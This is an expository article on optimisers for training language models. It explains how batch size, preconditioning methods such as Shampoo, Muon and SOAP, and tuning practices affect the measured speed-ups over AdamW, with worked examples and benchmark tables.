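With a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer steps, so each step has to make more progress. SGD can't just take longer steps, because the steepest direction limits how long they can be. A preconditioner allows longer steps but increases the noise in flat directions.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, prove that changing the batch size can reverse the ranking of two optimizers. For any large enough budget of examples, there is a two-dimensional quadratic loss on which SGD beats Newton's method at a batch size of one but loses to it when the whole budget goes into a single batch, even if both methods use their best learning rate and momentum. The loss is steep and noise-free in one direction and flat and noisy in the other.

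A numerical example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose the curvature is 100 in a steep direction and 1 in a flat one, and training starts at distance 1 from the minimum along each. A single example's gradient has noise of variance 1 in the flat direction and none in the steep one. Each method has a budget of 10,000 examples and uses its best constant learning rate without momentum.

| Batch size | Steps | Final loss, SGD | Final loss, Newton's method |
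|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.00015 | 0.00020 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.00020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.00005 |

At a batch size of one, both methods need a low learning rate to average out the noise. Newton's method progresses at the same rate in both directions, so the low learning rate also slows it along the steep direction, where SGD moves 100 times faster. When the batch is so large that there is only one step, SGD can cover the full distance along the steep direction but only 1% of it along the flat one. Newton's method can cover the full distance along both, and the large batch removes most of the noise that Newton's method would have amplified.

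Adam does not use the Hessian, but it also benefits from cleaner gradients. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, explain this with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its slope to choose the direction. Suppose a parameter's true slope is a tenth as large as the noise in one example's gradient. With one example, the sign is right 54% of the time, so net progress averages 8% of the step length. With 100 examples, the sign is right 84% of the time and net progress averages 68%. Plain SGD with a fixed learning rate η moves by η times the true slope on average, whatever the batch size. It gains from a larger batch only if it can raise η, and the steep directions soon prevent that.

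Dang and colleagues found signs of the same bottleneck in a language model trained with Muon. Partway through training, they increased its batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens and raised the learning rate by the square-root rule, which raised the loss above that of a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the change but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. For most of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 1,024 small-batch steps. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling.

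Batch size also changes the ranking of newer optimisers. Dang and colleagues tuned five of them separately at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, and Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimiser, had the lowest at 2 million.

### SGD, signed momentum and Adam on language models

For *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models to find out which parts of Adam matter. In their main comparison, the models had 160 million parameters and were trained on 3.2 billion tokens, in batches of about 524,000 tokens. They tuned each method's learning rate, and its momentum if it had any, then repeated the best configurations with three random seeds.

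They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's loss equals that of a uniform guess among 20 tokens. The last column below converts the differences back into loss.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Loss above Adam's |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 | 0 |
| Signum (the sign of the averaged gradient) | 23.23 | 0.06 |
| RMSprop (Adam without momentum) | 27.04 | 0.21 |
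| SGD with momentum, each entry of the update capped | 33.40 | 0.42 |
| SignSGD (the sign of the latest gradient) | 36.78 | 0.52 |
| SGD with momentum, length of the gradient capped | 37.76 | 0.55 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 | 0.90 |

The fairest figure for SGD is probably 37.76, the result with clipping, because language models are normally trained with clipping, which caps the length of the gradient. Signum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between unclipped SGD and Adam, which suggests that most of Adam's advantage comes from giving all parameters steps of similar size. Even so, Adam needed only three quarters as many tokens as Signum to reach Signum's final loss.

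*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024), by Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, found no such penalty for signed momentum. According to *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), by Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, it found that signed momentum, Adam and two other adaptive methods reached comparable losses, and only SGD did worse. The length of the training sequences may explain part of the disagreement. When Orvieto and Gower shortened theirs from 2,048 to 512 tokens, Adam's advantage over signed momentum fell from about 1.4 points of perplexity to about 0.7.

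### Rare words or uneven curvature?

In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues proposed the uneven frequency of words as one explanation for SGD's weakness. A common word such as "the" appears in every batch, while a rare one is missing from most, so the parameters that predict the rare word have a small average gradient. SGD therefore learns the word slowly, while Adam's division by √v̂ largely removes the difference. According to a summary of this work by Srećković and colleagues, SGD reduced the loss on rare tokens much more slowly than Adam did, and the gap vanished when all classes were equally common.

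*Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) attributes the gap to the architecture instead. The parameter blocks of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, have very different curvatures, whereas those of a convolutional image network are more alike. A learning rate low enough for the block with the highest curvature is too low for the others.

Srećković and colleagues illustrated the curvature account with a quadratic loss in nine dimensions, split into three blocks. They arranged the same nine curvatures, from 1 to 5,000, in two ways. The first grouped similar curvatures in each block, such as 1, 2 and 3, while the second mixed them, such as 1, 99 and 4,998. Adam's advantage over SGD was largest in the first arrangement, where the curvatures differed between blocks. But larger batches helped Adam in both arrangements and SGD in neither, so differences between blocks amplify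 the effect of batch size but are not its only cause.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested these explanations on text, images, genomes and molecules. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each setting, clipped gradients for both optimisers, and compared final training losses.

| Setting | What it tests | SGD's loss relative to Adam's |
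|---|---|---|
| Transformer on the human genome, five almost equally common symbols | Whether the gap needs rare tokens | 11% higher |
| Transformer predicting a numerical property of molecules | Whether it needs classes at all | 20% higher |
| Modernised transformer on images, a few common classes and many rare ones | Whether rare classes are enough | 3% higher |
| Text model with convolutions instead of attention | Whether it needs attention | 10% higher |
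| Transformer on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection | Whether a transformer's uneven blocks are enough | 12% lower |

Neither rare words nor a transformer's uneven blocks can fully explain the gap between SGD and Adam. A gap exists without rare tokens, and it nearly disappears in one setting with rare classes, a modified version of an experiment by Kunstner and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues reproduced a gap of 0.183 in loss with the original design, but a newer network design and gradient clipping reduced it to 0.012.

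Small changes to a network can also reverse the ranking. On ImageNet-21K, SGD reached a 13% lower loss than Adam with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. After Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's normalisation method, activation function (the non-linear function applied to each unit's output) and type of convolution, SGD's loss was 12% higher than Adam's.

On text, much of the gap comes from a few layers. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with SGD, its final loss was 0.312 higher than with Adam. Using Adam only for the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, removed 69% of the gap. Using it only for the input embeddings, which represent the words, removed 33%. Using it for both of these and the normalisation layers removed 88%. The output layer's large effect fits the rare-word account, because each word has its own parameters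 there, but that account doesn't explain why the gap depends on batch size.

Srećković and colleagues checked this by sorting tokens into ten groups by frequency. With batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD trailed Adam in every group, and most of all on rare tokens. With batches of 64, the gap was no longer larger for rare tokens, even though the token frequencies hadn't changed. At the larger batch size, they also combined the direction of one optimiser's update with the length of the other's. Each combination performed about as well as the optimiser that supplied the direction. SGD's main problem with large batches is therefore the direction of its steps, which is why clipping their length helps only in part.

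Zhang and colleagues look for a condition on curvature and noise rather than a single cause. They compare convergence bounds for sign descent and normalised SGD, which takes steps of fixed length. For a quadratic loss with independent directions, let r be the sum of all curvatures divided by the largest. If r is above roughly the cube root of the number of parameters, normalised SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If r is below it, sign descent has the better bound, either at every batch size or only above some batch size. With a billion parameters the threshold is about 1,000, so sign descent can have the better bound only when relatively few directions account for most of the curvature. These are upper bounds on error, so the method with the better bound need not be faster in practice.

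### What happens at very small batches

Srećković and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, in sequences of 512, and tuned the learning rate and momentum. The gap between SGD and Adam grew rapidly with batch size.

| Batch size in sequences | Batch size in tokens | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
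| 256 | 131,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 524,000 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

SGD still trails Adam at the smallest batch here, but it moved ahead in longer runs with even smaller batches. At about 16,000 tokens per batch, SGD with momentum reached a lower loss than Adam after 500,000 steps on a 410-million-parameter model and after 850,000 steps on a 1-billion-parameter model. Srećković and colleagues conclude that SGD's critical batch size is close to a single sequence, whereas Adam continues to gain from much larger batches.

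Marek and colleagues reduced the batch size to as little as one sequence and also removed momentum from SGD. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens and searched a dense grid of settings for SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. All four did best at the smallest batch size, where they reached similar losses. The differences between them widened as batches grew.

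Their results for larger models are more mixed. At 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with a batch of one sequence matched AdamW with a batch of 512, but they tried four learning rates for SGD and ran AdamW only at its published default settings. At 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rate of both, SGD was slightly worse.

They also found a reason earlier experiments had made Adam look poor at small batches. Adam's average of squared gradients multiplies the weight of old values by β₂ at each step, so with smaller batches it covers fewer tokens. Keeping that number of tokens fixed when the batch size changes from B to B′ requires changing β₂ to β₂^(B′/B), so 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of one. With this adjustment, small-batch Adam matched or beat large-batch AdamW.

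In the runs with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, Srećković and colleagues left β₂ at 0.95 with batches of about 16,000 tokens. Under Marek and colleagues' rule, if 0.95 suits batches of 1 million tokens, β₂ should have been about 0.999 in these runs, which weakens the evidence that SGD can overtake Adam. Zhang and colleagues found that SGD gains on Adam at small batches in text, image and molecule models, but they also note that tuning β₁ and β₂ separately brings Adam closer to SGD as the batch size approaches one. The pattern did not hold in all their experiments, since Adam led at every batch size on the genome and SGD led with ResNet-50 even at 65,536 images per batch. For language models, the safest conclusion is that SGD comes close to Adam at very small batches, but it is uncertain whether SGD can beat a fully tuned Adam.

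At very small batches, plain SGD therefore uses data almost as efficiently as AdamW. It is also almost as efficient per FLOP, since an SGD step needs no more arithmetic. Its inefficiency is in the number of steps it needs, and so in training time on parallel hardware. This does not show that either method is near the efficiency frontier. The four optimisers may have reached similar losses on the 30-million-parameter model only because these particular rules behave alike when noise dominates.

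### The cost of small batches on parallel hardware

Small batches save memory if they make Adam's running averages unnecessary, but they use chips poorly. Marek and colleagues found that batches of one or two sequences lowered hardware utilisation by 30% to 70%, which makes the same computation take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. For practical training, they instead recommend the smallest batch that gives full throughput, which requires at least several hundred tokens per chip. The total batch can be as small as a few thousand tokens on a single chip, but a large cluster may need many millions.

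At 500 tokens per chip, a batch of 16,000 tokens keeps only about 30 chips busy. More chips do not help much, because each step needs the parameters from the previous one. A run of 10 trillion tokens at this batch size would take about 610 million steps, or nearly two years at ten steps a second. With batches of 16 million tokens, it would take about 610,000 steps.

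## How do matrix-based optimisers work, and how much do they save in fair tests?

Large clusters need large batches, and a better preconditioner saves the most steps when batches are large. Adam's preconditioner gives every parameter its own step length but ignores how parameters interact. Matrix-based optimisers recover some of that information from the layout of the network. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Parameters in the same row contribute to the same output, and parameters in the same column multiply the same input, so gradients within a row or column are related.

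A preconditioner that used all these relations would be as large as the Hessian, with a trillion entries for a single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. Shampoo, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses one matrix for the rows and one for the columns, with two million entries in total.

### Shampoo

Let W be a weight matrix and G its gradient, arranged in the same shape. At each step Shampoo updates two running totals and then the weights:

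L ← L + GGᵀ, R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Each entry of GGᵀ measures how much the gradients of two rows point the same way, and GᵀG does the same for columns. To raise L to the power −1/4, Shampoo keeps L's eigenvectors (the directions that L only stretches) and raises each eigenvalue (the amount of stretching) to that power. Since L and R both grow with the square of the gradient, the two factors together divide G by its typical size, much as Adam divides by √v̂, but Shampoo does this along directions that combine many parameters. Later versions replace the totals with running averages and add momentum.

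### What happens to a 2×2 gradient

Any matrix is a sum of parts that each map one input direction to one output direction, and the strengths of these parts are the matrix's singular values. For example, a gradient with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3) has a part of strength 5 that acts on the sum of the two inputs and a part of strength 1 that acts on their difference.

On its first step, Shampoo divides each part by its strength, which leaves two parts of strength 1. Setting all singular values to 1 while keeping the directions is called orthogonalisation. Adam's first step instead replaces each entry with its sign.

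| Update | Rows of the update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | (3, 2), (2, 3) | 5 and 1 |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Shampoo, first step | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

The gradient contains both parts, but all four entries have the same sign, so Adam's update omits the weaker one. Shampoo's update gives both parts equal weight.

Orthogonalisation also gives the largest predicted drop in loss of any update that changes the layer's output by at most one unit for any input of length one. If we shrink each update to meet this limit, the predicted drop per unit of learning rate is 5.2 for SGD, 5 for Adam and 6 for the orthogonalised update. Whether the real loss falls faster depends on whether the weaker part carries information or noise, since orthogonalisation amplifies it either way.

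### Muon

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, orthogonalises the momentum instead of keeping L and R. With M as the running sum of gradients, a step consists of

M ← βM + G

X ← βM + G

O ← the orthogonalised X

W ← W − η s O − η λ W

The second line adds the latest gradient once more, which is Nesterov's form of momentum. The factor s is 1 for square and wide matrices and √(rows/columns) for tall ones. The last term is weight decay.

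Computing singular values exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides X by its overall size (the root of the sum of its squared entries) and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The formula keeps the directions the same and changes each singular value x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. In the 2×2 example, the singular values start at 0.98 and 0.20. They are 0.72 and 0.64 after one pass, and 0.72 and 0.80 after five. They never settle at exactly 1, but they are now nearly equal, whereas one was originally about five times the other. The procedure uses only matrix multiplications, which chips perform quickly.

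Muon updates only the weight matrices in the network's hidden layers, while AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation parameters. According to NVIDIA, developers used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the strongest open models of their time.

### SOAP

SOAP, which Vyas and colleagues also introduced in 2024, keeps Shampoo's L and R as running averages but uses only their eigenvectors. It stores these as the columns of two matrices, Q_L and Q_R, and refreshes them every few steps. The rest of the step is Adam in rotated coordinates:

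1. Rotate the gradient: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R.
2. Update Adam's two averages with G′ and form Adam's usual ratio N = m̂/(√v̂ + ε).
3. Rotate back and step: W ← W − η Q_L N Q_Rᵀ.

In the 2×2 example, the rotation turns the gradient into a matrix with 5 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adam's division makes both values 1, and rotating back gives the same update as Shampoo's.

The methods diverge on later steps because SOAP stores the typical size of past gradients and Muon does not. Suppose the strong part of the gradient flips between +5 and −5 from batch to batch, while the weak part stays at +1. With β = 0.95, and ignoring Nesterov's correction, the running average shrinks the strong part to about 0.13. Muon then orthogonalises the average, which makes the two parts about the same size. SOAP instead divides each part by its typical size, 5 for the strong part and 1 for the weak one,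 so it moves only about 0.026 along the strong direction and 1 along the weak one.

### What the extra matrices cost

For each parameter of a square matrix, AdamW stores two numbers and Muon stores one. SOAP stores six: Adam's two averages, the matrices L and R, and a set of eigenvectors for each. Shampoo with momentum stores three, or five if it also keeps the computed roots. Both need more for long matrices. SOAP would store 10.5 numbers per parameter for a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, but splitting the matrix into square blocks and treating each block separately brings that back to six.

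A Newton–Schulz pass over an n × n matrix takes three matrix products, or 3n³ multiplications, so five passes take 15n³. Ordinary training takes about three multiplications per parameter per token, or 3n²B for a batch of B tokens. Orthogonalisation therefore increases the work by a fraction of about 5n/B. This is 2% for a matrix of width 4,096 and a batch of 1 million tokens, and 47% for a matrix of width 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens.

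Measured time can be higher than expected from this count. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) timed a 1-billion-parameter model on a single chip with a batch size of 1,024, and Newton–Schulz took 8.8% of each Muon iteration. SOAP needs fewer multiplications than Muon on most steps, but refreshing its eigenvectors uses an operation that parallel chips perform slowly. This helps explain why the savings Volkova and colleagues measured for SOAP were much smaller in hours than in tokens.

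### Eleven optimisers under equal tuning

Papers introducing new optimisers often claimed to match AdamW with half the steps or tokens. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. An optimiser has around ten hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of the warmup, when the learning rate rises. Many researchers had copied these settings from the published GPT-3 recipe, including its peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that changing only this learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. In their sweeps for AdamW at 130 million parameters, they settled on 0.008, about thirteen times the copied value.

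They then compared eleven optimisers on language models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Training lengths ran from one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. The tuning had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and training length, they varied every hyperparameter of every optimiser, one at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 and repeated the rounds until nothing helped.
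2. Many settings turned out to suit all six cases. For six further combinations they retuned only those that did not, which meant four settings for AdamW but just the learning rate for Muon.
3. They fitted formulas for how the best settings change with model size and data, and used them for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full sweep for AdamW at that size improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

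Each speed-up is the number of tokens AdamW would need to match a competitor's final loss, estimated from a curve fitted to AdamW's own final losses, divided by the number the competitor used. No optimiser's speed-up exceeded 1.4. The matrix-based methods reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters. These methods were SOAP, Muon, Kron (which learns its preconditioners by a different procedure) and Scion (a close relative of Muon). Methods that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2. The best of these were NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov's momentum), MARS (which corrects each gradient by its change since the last step) and Cautious (which skips updates that disagree in sign with the current gradient). Two methods designed to save memory, Lion and Adam-mini, were at most 5% slower than AdamW.

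The table gives final losses for the 520-million-parameter models.

| Optimiser | Uses matrices? | 2 × Chinchilla | 4 × Chinchilla | 8 × Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 3.002 | 2.945 | 2.900 |
| SOAP | Yes | 3.004 | 2.944 | 2.899 |
| Kron | Yes | 3.009 | 2.946 | 2.900 |
| Scion | Yes | 3.007 | 2.952 | 2.904 |
| NAdamW | No | 3.013 | 2.955 | 2.907 |
| MARS | No | 3.015 | 2.955 | 2.906 |
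| Cautious | No | 3.017 | 2.956 | 2.910 |

The matrix-based methods all beat the rest at each length, but not by much. In the last column, NAdamW's loss is 0.007 higher than Muon's. Doubling the training data lowered the loss by about 0.045 at this point, so NAdamW could close the gap with roughly 10% more tokens.

Wen and colleagues report that Muon is best for short runs and that SOAP and Kron overtake it at eight times the Chinchilla length. They conjecture that SOAP and Kron do better in long runs because they keep a memory of past gradient sizes, which Muon lacks. The evidence that the ranking changes is weak. With 300 million parameters and sixteen times the Chinchilla length, SOAP finished with a loss of 2.990 and Muon with 2.991, a smaller difference than the 0.003 they required before accepting a new setting. The advantage of matrix-based over scalar-based optimisers is better supported,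 since it appears at all three model sizes, but it narrows in the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, where the speed-up falls to about 1.1.

These speed-ups are measured in tokens rather than time, on the grounds that good software can keep the extra time matrix methods take below 10% per step. A 10% overhead would reduce a 1.3× speed-up in tokens to about 1.2× in hours.

### A benchmark that ranked Muon lower

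At almost the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ranked the optimisers differently in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained about 2,900 models, using some 30,000 GPU hours. At the largest model size, 720 million parameters, with batches of 1 million tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly outperformed the rest, including Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix is Adam with a second, much slower running average of the gradients, so it can follow trends that persist for thousands of steps.

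The two benchmarks disagree less than they appear to, because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. They do conflict directly over MARS, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used models with 124 million parameters and batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. As batches grow, the advantage should shift from methods that average noise away to methods with better preconditioners.

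That account fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. In the runs of Semenov and colleagues, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved with larger ones, reaching second place with batches of 262,000 tokens. If small batches explained its success, it should have done worse as batches grew.

Tuning is a more convincing explanation for the result at 720 million parameters, where the two studies used similar batch sizes. Semenov and colleagues tuned each method at roughly the Chinchilla length and mostly kept those settings for other lengths. According to Wen and colleagues, Semenov's team used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 at this size, some of them carried over from smaller models, while the best values in Wen's sweeps at 520 million parameters were 0.004 to 0.008. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the parameters that Muon leaves to AdamW, which improved Muon's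 results. Nobody has yet run both protocols on the same models, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Muon's measured benefit also depends on the version tested. Semenov and colleagues compared the original, which lacked weight decay on some parameters, with D-Muon, a variant that applies it to all of them. D-Muon did much better at every model size they tested. Someone who saw only the original's results would conclude that orthogonalisation hardly helps.

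### Comparisons in hours

AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, measures training time directly. Each entry must train a set of networks, without changing them, to a fixed quality on identical hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first round, in which ten teams submitted 18 entries. In the main category, an entry could try five settings per task, drawn from the same search range for all tasks.

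A distributed version of Shampoo won, taking 28% less time on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. The table shows the share of the allowed time that three of the entries needed, using figures from Kasimbeg and colleagues.

| Task | NAdamW baseline | Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
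| Classifying images, transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Classifying images, ResNet-50 | Missed target | Missed target | Missed target |
| Recognising speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Recognising speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Shampoo's gain ranges from 5% on one speech task to more than half on images and molecules. All three optimisers failed on ResNet-50, so they are treated as equal there in the average. The runner-up, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 2% slower on average and uses no matrix preconditioner. It keeps AdamW's update but replaces the usual decline of the learning rate with a running average of the parameters. The first round therefore showed that AdamW can be improved on, and that doing so does not require treating gradients as matrices.

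*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which was the first to include Muon. Each of the thirteen entries had to use a single group of settings for all nine tasks, which included a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The second-place entry was called AdEMAMix, but its slow average needed 500,000 steps to reach full strength and no task lasted much longer than 100,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A genuine AdEMAMix finished twelfth, although on the language model it needed only 27% of the time budget, against 38% for the baseline. The better of two Muon entries came sixth.

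Muon's place reflects the rule about settings more than the algorithm. Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran 100 random configurations of several optimisers on every task and scored each by how quickly it reached the target. With the best configuration for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With the best single configuration for all nine, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99. The same search thus gives Muon a lead of 31% or a deficit of 6%, depending on how much retuning the user can afford. (Where a run missed the target, the score relies on an extrapolated finishing time.)

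Software accounted for less of the difference between the two Muon entries than settings did. The stronger entry divided the orthogonalisation among the chips instead of having every chip do all of it. In a step-by-step comparison of the entries, dividing the work raised the score by 0.017 with the weaker settings and by 0.040 with the better ones. The better settings added 0.109.

### Muon against AdamW in matched pairs

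Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, separated data, time and tuning in one small experiment. They trained two language models, of 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and an image transformer on two versions of a data set. For each task they tried 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW, then ran each optimiser's best configuration with five random seeds. Paired runs began with the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

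Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs. It cut the loss by 5% and 7% on the language models and by 12% and 26% on images. When Akhtar and colleagues instead compared the average loss over the run at equal training time, AdamW was 7% better on the smaller language model and 3% better on the larger one. Muon was still about 20% better on images.

The reason was that Muon's optimiser took between 56% and 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW, so Muon processed less than half as many tokens per second. Muon's share was so high because the models were tiny and each batch held only 4,096 tokens. By the 5n/B rule, orthogonalisation adds about 31% to 47% to the arithmetic for models and batches of this size. The small matrices probably also used the chip inefficiently, though the experiment did not measure this. If the overhead had been near the 8.8% in *Spectral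 Allocation*, Muon's advantage per token would probably have been an advantage in training time too.

The language runs were also very short, at about 20 million tokens. That is roughly one token per parameter, whereas a Chinchilla-optimal run would use 20 tokens per parameter. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking can depend on the resource, but it provides little evidence about which optimiser is faster on a large cluster.

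The tuning budget also mattered. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how much worse a user would do, on average, by trying only a few of the 23 configurations, chosen at random.

| Configurations tried | AdamW, shortfall from its best | Muon, shortfall from its best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With a single attempt, Muon's shortfall is larger than its advantage over AdamW on the language models, which was 3% to 4% by the same measure. After five attempts, most of that advantage remains. The figures depend on the range of settings in each pool, so a wider range for one optimiser would make it look harder to tune.

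### How a speed-up of 1.3 becomes a claim of 2

A weak baseline has the largest effect, because it multiplies the apparent gain. If poor settings make AdamW use twice the tokens it needs, a method with no advantage will seem twice as fast, and one with a true speed-up of 1.3 will seem 2.6 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found that claims of a 2× speed-up for several methods, including MARS and Cautious, came from comparisons with AdamW at low learning rates. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, reported a 2× speed-up for Muon, using AdamW learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that a later study by the company Essential AI put Muon's advantage in tokens at only 1.1 to 1.2×.

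Comparing models in the middle of training can mislead even when both optimisers are well tuned. A high learning rate makes fast progress along the valley floor of the loss surface, but noise keeps pushing the parameters up the valley's sides. When the learning rate declines at the end of training, the parameters settle and the loss falls sharply. Suppose that halfway through, run A's loss is 0.15 above the minimum, with 0.05 due to the distance left to travel along the valley and 0.10 due to noise. Run B's loss is 0.12 above the minimum, with 0.08 due to distance and 0.04 due to noise. B looks better at this point, but once the noise is gone, A has the lower loss, at 0.05 above the minimum against 0.08. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross in this way several times. They point out that one of the Kimi team's comparisons used models whose learning rates had not fully declined, and that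 the claim of a 2× speedup for another optimiser, SPlus, came from runs with a constant learning rate.

Their explanation for the 2× to 3× speed-ups claimed for two other methods, SWAN and DION, is weaker. They suggest that matrix methods may have a larger advantage with less data than the Chinchilla ratio, which is what those comparisons used. But this fits badly with their own finding that the speed-up over AdamW grows with the amount of data.

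The choice of which resource to measure can inflate a result even when the experiment has no errors. One track of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model, counts only optimiser steps. Prime Intellect says the track fixes the network and data but sets no time limit. An entry can therefore set a record even if it takes more hours than the previous record.

### Can careful tests understate a new method?

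Differences in tuning can also favour AdamW. Engineers have spent a decade learning which settings suit it, and they developed today's network designs while training with it or its relatives. A benchmark that keeps the design fixed and allows only a short search for a new optimiser's settings may measure that head start as well as the algorithm.

The benchmarks themselves show signs of this. Wen and colleagues state that NAdamW beats Muon on the 130-million-parameter model at sixteen times the Chinchilla length, with a final loss of 3.200 against 3.202 for Muon at a learning rate of 0.008. Their tables also list a Muon run with half that learning rate, which finished at 3.192 and would reverse the order. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran SOAP only once per training length, with extrapolated settings. SOAP finished far behind AdamW in the shortest run, at 2.940 against 2.905, but ahead in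 all the longer ones, which suggests poor settings for that run rather than a weakness in SOAP. In these runs they also split SOAP's matrices into blocks and stored its momentum at lower precision, and they acknowledge that both changes may have made it perform somewhat worse.

Tests on one or a few chips may also understate the savings from matrix-based methods because they use small batches. With small batches, orthogonalisation takes up a larger share of the computation and preconditioning helps less. The results of Li and colleagues' benchmark are similar to AlgoPerf's on overhead but differ on robustness. Matrix-based methods added considerable overhead per step, but they carried over to new architectures and tasks more stably than any other family.

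AlgoPerf's search gives a rough idea of how much better tuning could add, because it used the best of 100 configurations of each optimiser for each task. Muon's score was then 1.31 times that of NAdamW, which is slightly faster than AdamW. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since Muon's search had to cover five hyperparameters and NAdamW's only three. Generous tuning turned Muon's small deficit into a lead of about the size that Wen and colleagues had measured in tokens, still well short of a factor of two.

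## Do the savings last as models grow?

Most of these comparisons used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while some laboratories now train models with a trillion. At that scale, a saving of 1.4× in a small test could stay the same, disappear or become many times larger. The outcome depends on whether the optimiser changes the coefficient of the scaling law or its exponent.

### A constant factor and a better exponent

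If model size and training data grow together in a good proportion, the final loss depends on compute C alone:

L = E + A/C^γ

An optimiser that lowers only A gives a constant gain. If an optimiser has a different exponent, γ′, setting the two losses equal gives its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = k × C^(γ′/γ − 1)

Here k depends only on the two coefficients. If γ′ is 20% larger than γ, the gain grows as C^0.2. The table compares this with a constant gain of 1.4, starting where the optimiser with the better exponent has no advantage.

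| Increase in compute | Constant factor | Exponent 20% larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 million times | 1.4 | 16 |

The better exponent outweighs the constant factor once compute has grown a little more than fivefold. Conversely, an optimiser with a smaller exponent than AdamW's could outperform AdamW in every small test but be less efficient at large scale.

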